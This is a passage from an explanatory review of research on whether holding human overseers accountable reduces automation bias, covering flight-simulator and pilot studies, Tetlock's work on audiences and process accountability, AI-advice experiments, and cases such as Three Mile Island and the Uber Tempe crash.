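Students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they expected to justify their speed or steering. Accountability made no measurable difference among airline pilots. The aspect of performance people expect to justify seems to matter as much as being accountable at all.

The reminder in the hiring experiment only briefly mentioned being questioned later. It was mainly about responsibility, which Kupfer and colleagues describe in *Check the box!* as the duty to carry out a task, as distinct from accountability. Other researchers have made the prospect of being questioned the main message.

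### Accuracy, speed or steering

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the main experiment in 2000 as *Accountability and automation bias*. They had 181 non-pilots fly five trials of W/PANES, the simulated flying task with an imperfect aid. They told one group that nobody was recording its performance. They told each of the other four groups that it would have to justify a different aspect of its performance in an interview afterwards: overall performance, response accuracy, response speed, or tracking (how well it steered).

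The groups that expected questions about accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors and checked the aid against the instruments more. The groups that expected questions about speed or tracking made no fewer errors and checked least.

This makes sense because steering never stops, so every look at the gauges takes the student's eyes off the moving circle. A student who expects questions about steering has a good reason to keep watching the circle and leave the gauges to the aid. One who expects questions about speed has reason to press the button as soon as the aid names it, because checking the gauges first takes time. Checking is worth the time to a student who must defend the accuracy of each response. A student who must defend the whole performance can't tell which part the interviewer will ask about, so neglecting any part is risky.

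The reduction in omission errors is the more surprising part of the result. In Skitka's experiment with individuals and pairs, neither an explanation of the errors nor a second person reduced omissions, apparently because the students had no attention to spare. But the accountable students noticed more of the events that the aid missed, even though they had the same steering to do. Some of the omissions that seemed to come from a lack of attention must therefore have come from how the students prioritized their tasks.

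Consistent with this, Skitka found in the first W/PANES experiment that students with the aid steered no better than students without it. They also rated the task as equally difficult and reported just as much effort. The aid had taken over part of the watching, but the students didn't visibly use the relief for anything else.

The experiment had about 36 people in each group, enough to detect a fairly large effect but not a small one. In the experiment with individuals and pairs, the number of errors out of six had a standard deviation of about 1.8. If the students in the 2000 experiment varied as much, two groups would have had to differ by about 0.85 errors for the difference to be statistically significant. Accountability for speed or steering could therefore have had a small effect, good or bad, that the experiment did not detect.

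The comparison group is also unusual, because few people at work are told that nobody is recording what they do. Being told this may have made these students careless. If so, the benefit of accountability for ordinary staff would be smaller than the experiment suggests. Such carelessness doesn't explain the differences among the other four groups, though, because they all expected an interview.

### Did the questions matter, or only the goal?

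Students who expect to justify their accuracy learn both that someone will question them and that accuracy matters most. Perhaps only the second lesson reduces errors. If so, an organisation could tell its staff to put accuracy first, without interviewing them about it.

Comparing the four groups partly tests this objection. If only specific goals matter, students should improve when the goal is accuracy but not when it is "overall performance", which is too vague to guide them. If only the prospect of being questioned matters, all four groups should try harder and make fewer errors.

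| Expected questions about | If only specific goals matter | If only being questioned matters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fewer errors | Fewer errors | Fewer errors |
| Overall performance | Little change | Fewer errors | Fewer errors |
| Speed | No fewer errors | Fewer errors | No fewer errors |
| Tracking | No fewer errors | Fewer errors | No fewer errors |

Neither explanation alone fits all four groups, because the overall-performance group improved without a specific goal, and the speed and tracking groups expected questions but didn't improve. Most likely, expecting questions makes people try harder, and what the questions are about determines where they direct the extra effort.

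Someone who favours the goal explanation could reply that "overall performance" is also a goal, though a broad one that includes accuracy. The students who heard that nobody was recording them may have concluded that they had no goal at all. On this view, the first two groups improved because they had a reason to care about getting the events right, not because of the interview.

Skitka's experiment with individuals and pairs provides some evidence against this reply. The experimenters emphasised to everyone that the job was to perform correctly and accurately. Even so, commanding them to check the aid did not significantly reduce the number of wrong directives they followed. These students had a clear goal but no interview to prepare for, and the goal seems to have had little effect. However, differences in procedure between the experiments may explain some of the contrast.

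Settling the question would take another group of students who hear that accuracy matters most and that someone is recording their performance, but who expect no interview. If they did as well as the students who had to justify their accuracy, the accuracy goal would be enough. If they did worse, expecting to explain themselves would account for the difference.

### Identifying targets with an unreliable aid

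Accountability also seems to have helped students with a different task. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task, in which a mistake can mean firing on one's own side or failing to recognise an enemy. They had help from an automated aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable, and only some of them were accountable for their performance.

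Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Shah and Bliss conclude that accountability may offset the harm done by an unreliable aid.

The study counted identification errors, which is not quite a measure of automation bias. People can misidentify a target because they followed bad advice, but also because the target is hard to see and the aid didn't help. Even a very careful person would have to do more of the work alone if the aid were right only 60% of the time.

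The experiment was also small, with 52 students divided among four combinations of reliability and accountability, or about 13 in each. With groups of that size, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, so a difference found only among students who were not held accountable may partly reflect chance. To show that accountability removed the difference, the gap between the two aids has to be reliably smaller for accountable students than for the others.

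Both aids were also wrong far more often than most people would tolerate at work. Someone whose aid is wrong in 20% or 40% of cases sees plenty of evidence that checking is worthwhile, and accountability only has to make them act on it. Accountability may reduce errors less where failures are rare.

### An interviewer who isn't there

In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University, Wilkins (2019) argues that the researchers in earlier experiments were present and acted as authority figures, which may have made people more compliant. To test whether accountability still changed how people worked with a computer without an authority figure, Wilkins posed as a research aide who knew little about the study.

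The 40 participants played a 16-minute game in which each ran one hospital and a computer agent ran another. Each patient needed a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon, for 45 or 60 seconds. The player could lend staff to the agent, which lent staff back about as generously as the player did. Every four minutes the workload shifted, so one hospital was busy while the other was quiet.

Half the participants saw a slide during training saying they would have to justify their strategies to a subject-matter expert in an interview at the end. The other half heard that a hard drive had failed and that the researchers were collecting no data. An unplugged drive lay beside the computer to make the story convincing.

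| Average per game | Expected an interview | Thought there were no data |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients treated by the agent | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated by the player | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated in both hospitals | 137.55 | 135.8 |

People who expected an interview lent the agent about 50% more staff than those who did not. The agent treated more patients as a result, while the players treated fewer. Wilkins tested eleven measures, but the difference in lending is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in the two hospitals' scores probably result from the extra lending, so they are not separate evidence that accountability works.

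Accountability changed how people shared the staff but did not clearly improve the joint result. Together, the two hospitals treated 1.75 more patients when the player was accountable. That difference was not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about two patients to a gain of about five.

Wilkins takes the extra lending as a sign that accountable people were more engaged with the automated system. They may also have lent more to prepare for the interview, since "I helped the other hospital" is an easy strategy to defend. They did not report working harder. On a questionnaire, they rated their effort at 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 3.4 for the others, and the difference was not significant.

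Wilkins also asked people how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, to measure how accountable they felt. Those who expected an interview felt slightly less prepared than those who did not (5.55 against 5.95 out of seven), though this difference could also be due to chance. The question was a doubtful measure because a person can feel very accountable but poorly prepared. Wilkins suggests that those who did not expect an interview may have felt confident because, with no data, nobody could dispute their account.

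None of this tests whether accountable people catch automation failures. The agent gave no diagnoses or advice, so the players had no wrong output to detect. The thesis shows that one sentence on a slide can change how people treat an automated partner when no authority figure is watching, but not that it would make them check a suspicious result. The participants also expected to face an expert at the end, so they still had an authority figure in mind even though none was in the room.

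### Pilots and the false fire

Airline pilots are a harder test of accountability because they know the instruments well and already work under close scrutiny. In their 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance on simulated flights where they could make both omission and commission errors. This had no significant effect on how well the pilots did.

Every pilot in the simulator shut down the engine after a false engine-fire message, so accountability made no difference to that error. Aviation Today says "virtually all" of them did so, and reports that the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available.

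The accountable pilots were therefore no better at resisting the false warning than the others. But with so few pilots, the study could have missed a modest benefit. For example, if 12 accountable pilots faced the warning and all 12 shut down the engine, that result would still be compatible with accountability preventing this error in up to about one pilot in five.

How people weigh risks may explain part of the result. Skitka's NASA report describes three studies in which people read about a conflict between a computer and a set of gauges and chose which to follow. The descriptions gave each source's reliability as 99%, 80% or 50%. In an aircraft scenario where each source called for a different action, people followed the more reliable one and showed no preference for the computer.

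In a scenario about a nuclear reactor, one source recommended shutting it down and the other doing nothing. People leaned towards shutting it down even when the source recommending that was the less reliable one, especially if wrongly keeping it running could release radioactivity. The false fire warning is similar, because only the message called for action and leaving a burning engine running could be disastrous. A pilot who expects to answer for the decision might find a needless shutdown easier to defend than an ignored fire.

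This explanation is hard to reconcile with the pilots' questionnaire answers, which show that they knew a rule that would have justified waiting. Phantom memory may also have contributed. A pilot who believes that other instruments confirmed the fire already has a good answer for an interviewer, so expecting an interview gives them no reason to check the instruments again.

### Pilots who said they felt accountable

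The results were more encouraging when Mosier and colleagues grouped the pilots by how accountable they said they felt, regardless of what the researchers had told them. Pilots made fewer errors and checked the automation more if they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation.

Two earlier publications also found that participants who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were significantly more likely to verify it and made significantly fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) studied two groups of people and based its conclusions on those who perceived themselves as accountable. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. The pilots in these publications were probably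 the same as in the 1998 article, so the three publications should not count as separate confirmations.

A comparison like this cannot show that feeling accountable makes pilots check more carefully, because nobody assigned the pilots to feel that way. Conscientious pilots may feel more accountable and also check more, without the feeling affecting how much they check. Suppose that in a group of 20 pilots, ten are careful and make an error 20% of the time, while the other ten make one 60% of the time. If eight of the careful pilots and two of the others say they feel accountable, the error rate will be 28% among those who feel accountable and 52% among the rest, even if the feeling has no effect.

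| | Careful pilots | Less careful pilots | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel accountable | 8 | 2 | 2.8 of 10 (28%) |
| Do not feel accountable | 2 | 8 | 5.2 of 10 (52%) |

In this example, the pilots who feel accountable make just over half as many errors as the other ten. The feeling has no effect on anyone's errors, though, so making the other ten feel accountable would not prevent any.

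Cause and effect could also run the other way. A pilot who has checked the instruments throughout a flight can justify how they used the automation, and so may say afterwards that they felt accountable for it. The wording makes this more likely, because feeling accountable for one's strategy with the automation is close to paying attention to it.

The comparison was also post hoc: the researchers did not plan it before they saw the data. Researchers who compare enough groupings will find a significant difference by chance. With ten independent comparisons and no real effects, the probability of finding at least one at the 5% significance level is about 40%. The same pattern appeared among students, which makes chance a less likely explanation but does not separate the effect of conscientiousness from that of accountability.

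If every pilot shut down the engine in response to the false fire warning, the pilots who felt accountable did so too. Their lower error rate must then have come from other events, and it gives no reason to think that feeling more accountable would have prevented the shutdown.

There are two possible explanations for why imposed accountability failed while felt accountability succeeded. The researchers' instructions may not have made the pilots feel any more accountable than they already did, in which case a more effective method might still improve their checking. Or the instructions may have made them feel more accountable, but that feeling does little to change how a pilot flies. The first explanation is more hopeful for the remedy, but we can't tell from the comparison among pilots which is correct.

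### Why students improved and pilots did not

The students probably felt much less accountable than the pilots to begin with. They had no professional reputation to protect in W/PANES, and the comparison group believed that nobody was recording its performance, so telling other students that they would face an interview created a large contrast. Airline pilots already answer to their employer, regulator and passengers. A pilot flying a simulator for researchers probably expects them to judge the result whatever the instructions say, so the promise of more scrutiny may have had little effect.

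What the students were asked to justify may have mattered too. Those who improved had to defend either their accuracy or everything they did, which in W/PANES gave them a direct reason to check the gauges. In an airliner, good performance also means flying smoothly, navigating, talking to air traffic control and responding quickly to emergencies. A pilot can take all of these seriously and still give little attention to checking the automation. When an engine seems to be on fire, responding quickly leaves less time for checking, as it did for the students who had to justify their speed.

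Errors were also easier to recognise in W/PANES, because one look at the gauges or the map could show whether the aid was right. The pilots had to notice, during an emergency, that several expected signs of fire were missing, and weigh this against a warning they had been trained to take seriously. Extra motivation helps most when people know where to look and how to interpret what they find.

In the 1998 study, the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. This comparison also lacked random assignment, so it doesn't prove that experience causes omissions. But it makes it harder to argue that accountability failed to help the pilots because they were already checking as well as anyone could.

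The difference between the student and pilot results may also be partly statistical. With about 36 students in each group, a difference between groups of roughly half a standard deviation would have been significant, but with 12 pilots in each of two groups, it would have had to be about 0.85 standard deviations. A realistic flight also has room for only a few automation failures, so each pilot's score depends heavily on one or two events. Accountability could therefore have helped the pilots about as much as it helped the students without producing a significant result.

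Researchers could test which of these explanations matters most by making pilots accountable specifically for verifying the automation and asking them before the flight how accountable they feel. If the pilots felt more accountable but checked no more, their problem would not be a lack of motivation. If they did check more, the earlier instructions were probably too weak or too general. The test would also need more failures than one false fire warning, since an event that every pilot gets wrong can't show who checked more carefully.

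## What kind of accountability improves judgement?

Accountability is most likely to improve judgement when people know, before they decide, that they will have to explain their reasoning to someone whose opinion they can't guess. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the psychological research, reached this conclusion. The effect also depends on whether people think the audience has a legitimate reason to ask, and whether the audience cares about how they decided or only about the result.

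Many workplaces don't meet these conditions. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. That makes it less surprising that accountability helped the students in W/PANES only under some instructions and made no measurable difference to the pilots. But as Wilkins points out, most of the research concerns how people deal with each other. It may not fully apply to people who oversee machines.

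### An audience with unknown views

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) shows how people respond to different audiences. The researchers asked 325 people about four controversial policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed that their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. The researchers told some of this second group that the other participant was liberal, told others that the participant was conservative, and gave the remainder no information about the participant's views.

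Some participants wrote down their thoughts on each policy before marking their opinion on a scale, and others wrote them afterwards. Coders then scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Thoughts that showed only one side of an issue scored 1, and thoughts that showed two sides without connecting them scored 3.

| Expected to justify opinions to | Complexity of thoughts before giving an opinion | Complexity of thoughts after giving an opinion |
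|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

The most complex thoughts came from people who had not yet given an opinion and did not know what their partner believed. They couldn't adopt their partner's view in advance, so they had to think of objections that anyone might raise.

People who knew their partner's views could take the easier option of moving towards them. On a seven-point scale where higher scores are more liberal, opinions averaged 4.80 among people who expected no conversation, 5.49 among those expecting to talk to a liberal and 4.37 among those expecting to talk to a conservative. Opinions shifted only when people wrote their thoughts first, so they seem to have persuaded themselves of the partner's view rather than adopting it automatically.

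When people had already given an opinion, accountability made their thinking simpler, because they put their effort into justifying that opinion.

The experiment shows how people think once they have committed themselves. It did not compare early notice with late notice, because all the accountable participants knew about the conversation before they gave an opinion. An overseer who learns of a review only after accepting an AI's answer is in much the same position, and will probably look for reasons why accepting it was right. A form where overseers give their reasons after clicking "accept" has the same weakness. It would be better if they had to state what the evidence shows before they could accept or reject the answer.

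The benefit was modest, about half a point on a seven-point scale, and complex thoughts about capital punishment are not necessarily more accurate than simple ones. But Tetlock and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which accountability made people less overconfident and more willing to revise a first impression when the evidence changed. An overseer whose first impression comes from an AI's answer needs to be willing to revise that impression.

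### Managers whose views everyone knows

Wilkins objects that in real life people usually know their audience: employees know their managers and have some idea of what they want. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, tested this with staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to, rather than the most accurate information.

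A thesis on performance ratings, *The social context of accountability*, gives the theory only partial support. Among 191 raters who expected a supervisor to review their ratings, those who knew the supervisor's view rated more harshly and less accurately. The theory predicts that those who did not know it would put in more effort, but they did not.

Wilkins's objection is weaker than it looks, because an overseer can know the reviewer well without knowing what the reviewer thinks about a particular case. If a manager reviews some cases in which the AI was right and some in which it was wrong, without revealing which are which, the overseer has no safe answer to fall back on. This works only if the manager has no obvious general preference. If everyone knows that the manager wants to prove the new system a success, accepting its output is always the safe answer.

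People also have to see the review as legitimate. Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2016), in *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*, warn that accountability can backfire when they don't. Their example is teachers who distrust statistical estimates of how much they contribute to their students' progress. Even a fair measure may fail to improve teaching if teachers suspect it is unfair. Similarly, an overseer might dismiss a review by someone who has never done the job, and learn to satisfy the reviewer without checking any better.

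The wording of the request may matter too. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, contrast demanding that people "justify" their views with asking them to help someone understand those views. They think such small differences could change how people respond, although researchers have yet to test many of them.

### Explaining the decision or answering for the result

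People under process accountability have to justify how they reached a decision, while those under outcome accountability are judged only by how it turned out. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared the two in 1996 by asking people to estimate probabilities. Patil and colleagues report that process accountability produced better-calibrated estimates. Estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen.

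One explanation is that process accountability is less stressful than outcome accountability. People who are judged on outcomes know that they must be right but not how, whereas people who are judged on their process know that they will be safe if they use a defensible procedure. Process accountability also directs their attention to the procedure, which they can control.

Some of the extra effort was not useful. According to Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017), people who had to justify their procedure in the 1996 study used more of both the relevant and the irrelevant information. The same may have happened in the hiring experiment, where people who had read the error warning spent their extra time on interview transcripts that did not reveal the errors.

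One reason Patil and colleagues give for doubting that the laboratory results apply to organisations is that some of the advantage of process accountability may come from respectful treatment. In most of the experiments, people under process accountability expected an interview about their reasoning, which may have made them feel that the researchers valued their views. People under outcome accountability often met nobody. In the study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, they were only offered a bonus.

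The other problem is that participants who had to justify their procedure usually did not know which procedure the researchers thought best, so they had to find one that would satisfy almost anyone. Organisations tend to write their procedures down, so an employee who is accountable for following a checklist knows exactly what is expected and may follow the checklist even when it is inadequate. A laboratory result about explaining one's reasoning is therefore poor evidence for making staff follow checklists.

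Three later studies in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability consistently led to better judgements than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where each piece of information contributes separately to the answer. The advantage disappeared in tasks where the meaning of one piece depends on another. For example, a falling tank level is a sign of a leak only when a valve is closed. Overseers often face problems like this, so explaining their reasoning may help them less than the early studies suggest.

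In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, Hoffmann and colleagues found that people who had to justify their procedure became less confident but no more accurate. More recently, *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found no significant benefit from either form of accountability in moral judgements.

Schools provide some evidence from real work. Gill and colleagues describe a programme in Cincinnati in which teachers observed and evaluated each other. The teachers became substantially better at raising their students' achievement, both during the year of evaluation and afterwards, although the evaluation covered only how they taught, not test results. Most field studies of high-stakes testing, a form of outcome accountability, also suggest benefits in at least some schools, grades or subjects. But many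 schools narrowed their teaching to the tested subjects, and in extreme cases teachers cheated.

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, discuss the same choice for intelligence analysts. Judging analysts by outcomes can reward the lucky and tempt managers to raise their accuracy scores by adding easy predictions. Judging them by process can become a ritual in which analysts spend their effort on looking rigorous. They don't think either danger justifies relying entirely on the other method.

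They also point out that accountability may change how readily people report a threat without making them better at recognising one, as the rarity of targets may in visual searches. An analyst who expects blame only for missing a country that is secretly building nuclear weapons will raise more false alarms, and one who expects blame for false alarms will miss more of these countries.

### What a clean record is worth

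Outcomes are a particularly weak measure of oversight when the automation rarely fails. Suppose a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and an overseer accepts everything it produces without looking. The overseer's record over 500 cases will be clean if the system happens to make no mistakes:

chance of a clean record = 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

An overseer who catches 80% of the errors lets one through only once in 5,000 cases, and has about a 90% chance of a clean record. If half of all overseers are like this and the other half never check anything, about 40% of those with clean records never check. The manager learns very little from a clean record, since the best guess without it would have been 50%.

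A longer record helps, but slowly. The non-checker's chance of a clean record falls to 5% only after about 3,000 cases. By then, the careful overseer has about a 45% chance of having missed at least one error, so a manager who punishes a single miss would also punish nearly half the careful overseers.

These figures hold only if someone eventually discovers every error. If only half are discovered, the non-checker's chance of an apparently clean record over 500 cases rises to 78%, so poor follow-up would make the oversight look better.

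Planted failures provide much stronger evidence because they don't depend on when the system happens to fail. Suppose the manager adds ten errors to the same 500 cases, and the careful overseer catches them as reliably as real ones.

| Result | Overseer who never checks | Overseer who catches 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| No real error missed in 500 cases | 61% | 90% |
| At least six of ten planted errors caught | 0% | 97% |

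Ten planted errors can't measure a catch rate precisely, but they easily separate someone who checks from someone who doesn't.

If the system logs which evidence an overseer opens before each decision, a manager can pick 20 decisions at random and see whether the overseer looked, without planting any errors. But people can open the right evidence without taking it in, as some students did in AutoCAMS. An overseer who has to answer for the log may also learn to open evidence just to make the log look good. Planted errors would expose both problems, because the overseer would open everything and still miss them.

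An overseer who missed a planted error without opening the evidence may need more time or a stronger reason to check, while one who opened it and still missed the error may need practice in recognising that kind of failure. Accountability and failure training can support each other. Training shows people which evidence reveals a failure, and a later conversation about their own cases gives them a reason to keep looking at it even after the system has worked for months.

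Such a conversation should cover cases chosen at random, including some in which the system was right. If managers ask only about cases that ended badly, they are judging outcomes again, and overseers who check nothing won't be questioned until one of their cases ends badly.

### Higher stakes and AI advice

Experiments with AI advice have mostly tested financial stakes or responsibility rather than the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock describe. In *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, answering once before and once after they saw an AI's prediction. The AI was right 86% of the time in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong about half the time.

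The first experiment compared 40 people who expected fixed pay with 45 who could lose money for wrong answers. For half the reviews, each error took $0.80 off a possible $2 bonus, so three errors would eliminate it. For the other half, each error took $0.10 off a $1 bonus.

People with high stakes who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one more often than people on fixed pay did, but the difference, though statistically significant, was very small. They were no better than people on fixed pay at keeping their own right answer when the AI was wrong, and people with low stakes were slightly worse at this.

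Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure makes people use AI advice more appropriately, and that higher stakes help them reject bad advice. The second conclusion holds only when high-stakes reviews are compared with low-stakes ones. People facing high stakes did no better at catching the AI's errors than people who had nothing to lose, and catching errors is what an overseer most needs to do.

Overall accuracy didn't improve either, even though people facing losses changed their answers more often after seeing the advice (16.3% of decisions, against 11.6% with fixed pay). Accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with money at stake, about what guessing would achieve. Extra motivation can't help much when people have no good way to tell a fake review from a real one.

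The financial penalty resembles outcome accountability, since people expected consequences but did not have to give reasons to anyone. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would have happened if they had expected to explain how they weighed the advice. Like the £0.75 bonus in the emissions experiment, which had no meaningful effect, the penalty suggests that money alone is a weak remedy.

Haduong and Smith also describe a survey of managers by Gazit and colleagues, in which pressure from responsibility overrode logical reasoning and led to less appropriate reliance on AI. Unlike the online workers, the managers had real responsibilities, but they only reported what they would do.

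### When the machine is easier to defend

People who expect to be questioned about a decision may follow a machine's advice because it is easy to defend, even if they doubt it. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) provides some indirect evidence. The study concerned how managers use algorithms, but it tested members of the general public on a more familiar task, estimating the value of a house.

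Participants imagined that they owned the house. Some needed its value to decide whether to sell, which the researchers call an operating decision. Others had to report the value on a business loan application, where they could expect more scrutiny. Everyone made a first estimate from photographs, details of the house and the prices of similar properties. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human estate agent and made a final estimate. Some also learned that the adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate.

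The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates $300,000, receives advice of $340,000 and settles on $330,000 has moved three quarters of the way towards the advice, a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

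When participants saw no accuracy rate, they relied on the algorithm more for the loan application than for the decision to sell. Showing an accuracy rate generally increased reliance on both advisers, but reliance on the algorithm rose less in the loan application. The researchers think people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the fact that the algorithm can be wrong.

Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted the greater reliance on the algorithm, so they ran another experiment to explain it. This time everyone reported a value without seeing an accuracy rate, and the researchers told some people to aim for objectivity and others for accuracy. Those aiming for objectivity more strongly preferred the algorithm to the human. The researchers conclude that people value algorithms when they want to appear objective.

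These results are consistent with defensive reliance but don't establish it. Being told to be objective is different from fearing blame, and the main experiment did not test whether people followed advice that was clearly wrong. Relying more on a good algorithm may also be sensible. The results show only that scrutiny can make an algorithm more attractive, at least while nothing draws attention to its errors.

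Research on hiring suggests a similar mechanism. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* mentions two studies in which accountable people showed more age bias than unaccountable ones when rating candidates, possibly because they chose what they expected their audience to find defensible. The audience's knowledge also matters. Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, describe how poorly informed citizens can reward officials for bad decisions.

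Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI is wrong about a case, and that overriding it is right whenever the AI is wrong. If both mistakes do equal harm, overriding is the better choice. But if the manager blames people three times as much for a wrong override as for accepting a wrong answer, the overseer can expect twice as much blame from overriding as from accepting. An overseer who wants to avoid blame could therefore accept an answer they think is probably wrong.

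expected blame for accepting = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

expected blame for overriding = 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

An overseer who wants to avoid blame will override the AI only if they think it has more than a 75% chance of being wrong, so they will accept even some answers they believe are probably wrong. The overseer doesn't overrate the AI, but their behaviour looks like strong automation bias. Failure training would do little for someone who already distrusts an answer and accepts it anyway.

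Organisations can create this imbalance unintentionally, for example by requiring a written explanation for every override but none for accepting the AI's answer. Accepting is then less work and less risky. Asking for reasons equally often in both cases would reduce the incentive to accept, as would showing the manager examples in which the AI was wrong and the overseer was right.

### A trial of responsibility for AI errors

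It may also matter who people think is responsible for the AI's errors. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* argues that people feel less accountable when nobody has said who must check the AI's output. A trial at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore is testing a related idea. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) describes its plan for two online experiments with about 400 people each.

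In the first, participants forecast the demand for products from two pieces of numerical information. One group works alone, and four groups have an AI forecasting tool. The researchers vary what these four groups hear about the tool's development and reliability, and whether the participant or an outside analytics team is responsible for its errors. They will measure how much weight people give to the tool's advice and how accurate their forecasts are.

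Being responsible for an error differs somewhat from having to explain a decision. The second experiment comes closer to capturing this difference by separating who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. If monitoring changes reliance but blame does not, organisations would have a reason to invest in reviews before rewriting their liability rules. The accuracy results will be essential because a change in reliance is an improvement only if people follow good advice and reject bad advice.

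The trial's registry entry, dated April 2026, contains no published results and lists the study as ongoing until December 2027. According to the entry, the plan was fixed before data collection, but the intervention started in January 2026, more than two months before registration. The January date may refer to preparation or a pilot. If it refers to the main experiment, the registration offers less protection against choosing the analysis after seeing the data.

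## When does holding the overseer accountable do harm?

Holding an overseer accountable does harm when that person had no realistic way to catch the error. It treats the overseer unfairly and reduces the pressure on the people who could have prevented the accident. A company that concludes an operator was careless may replace the operator and keep the display that misled them.

To catch an error, an overseer needs time to check, information that reveals the problem, the skill to interpret it, and the authority to stop or overrule the system. Motivation can't make up for a lack of any of these. Suppose an overseer has to approve 400 AI outputs in a seven-hour shift, and a proper check takes four minutes. Even without a break, the overseer can check only 105 of them. If each check catches 80% of errors and nothing marks the suspicious outputs, the overseer will catch about 21% of all errors.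 Threatening the overseer with a reprimand will hardly change that figure. Adding a second overseer would double it.

Jovchevski and colleagues similarly associate weak automation bias (not looking at the evidence) with negligence, but exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. By this standard, an overseer who properly checks 105 outputs is not negligent about the other 295, though one who checks only five might be.

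### Blamed for what the instruments didn't show

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for an accident, even if the operator had little control over what went wrong. Elish compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's clearest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as intended, and a relief valve opened to release pressure. The valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes should have supplied more water, but someone had left the valves on those pipes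 closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this.

The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level either. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but also reported that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish points out that managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

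The operators made the accident worse, since the plant might have recovered if they had left the pumps running. But they were acting on wrong information and had no good way to correct it. They also overruled automation that was working properly, which is the reverse of automation bias, so training them to be more suspicious of it would not have helped.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could learn of an overdose only from patients who felt pain, and the press and the courts focused on the software and its manufacturer. Elish suggests they did so partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Moral crumple zones may therefore be most likely in the days after a dramatic accident, when people know who was operating the machine but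 not yet what its controls showed. But Elish's argument is based on a few well-known cases, so we can't use it to estimate how often operators are blamed unfairly.

### An operator who could have stopped the car

The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is harder to judge. An Uber test car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had switched off the car's original collision warning and emergency braking, and its own system relied on the operator to avoid a crash. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about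 a second before the impact.

Elish treats the Uber crash as a likely moral crumple zone, because early coverage and the local police chief focused on the operator more than on Uber's design choices. But the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors.

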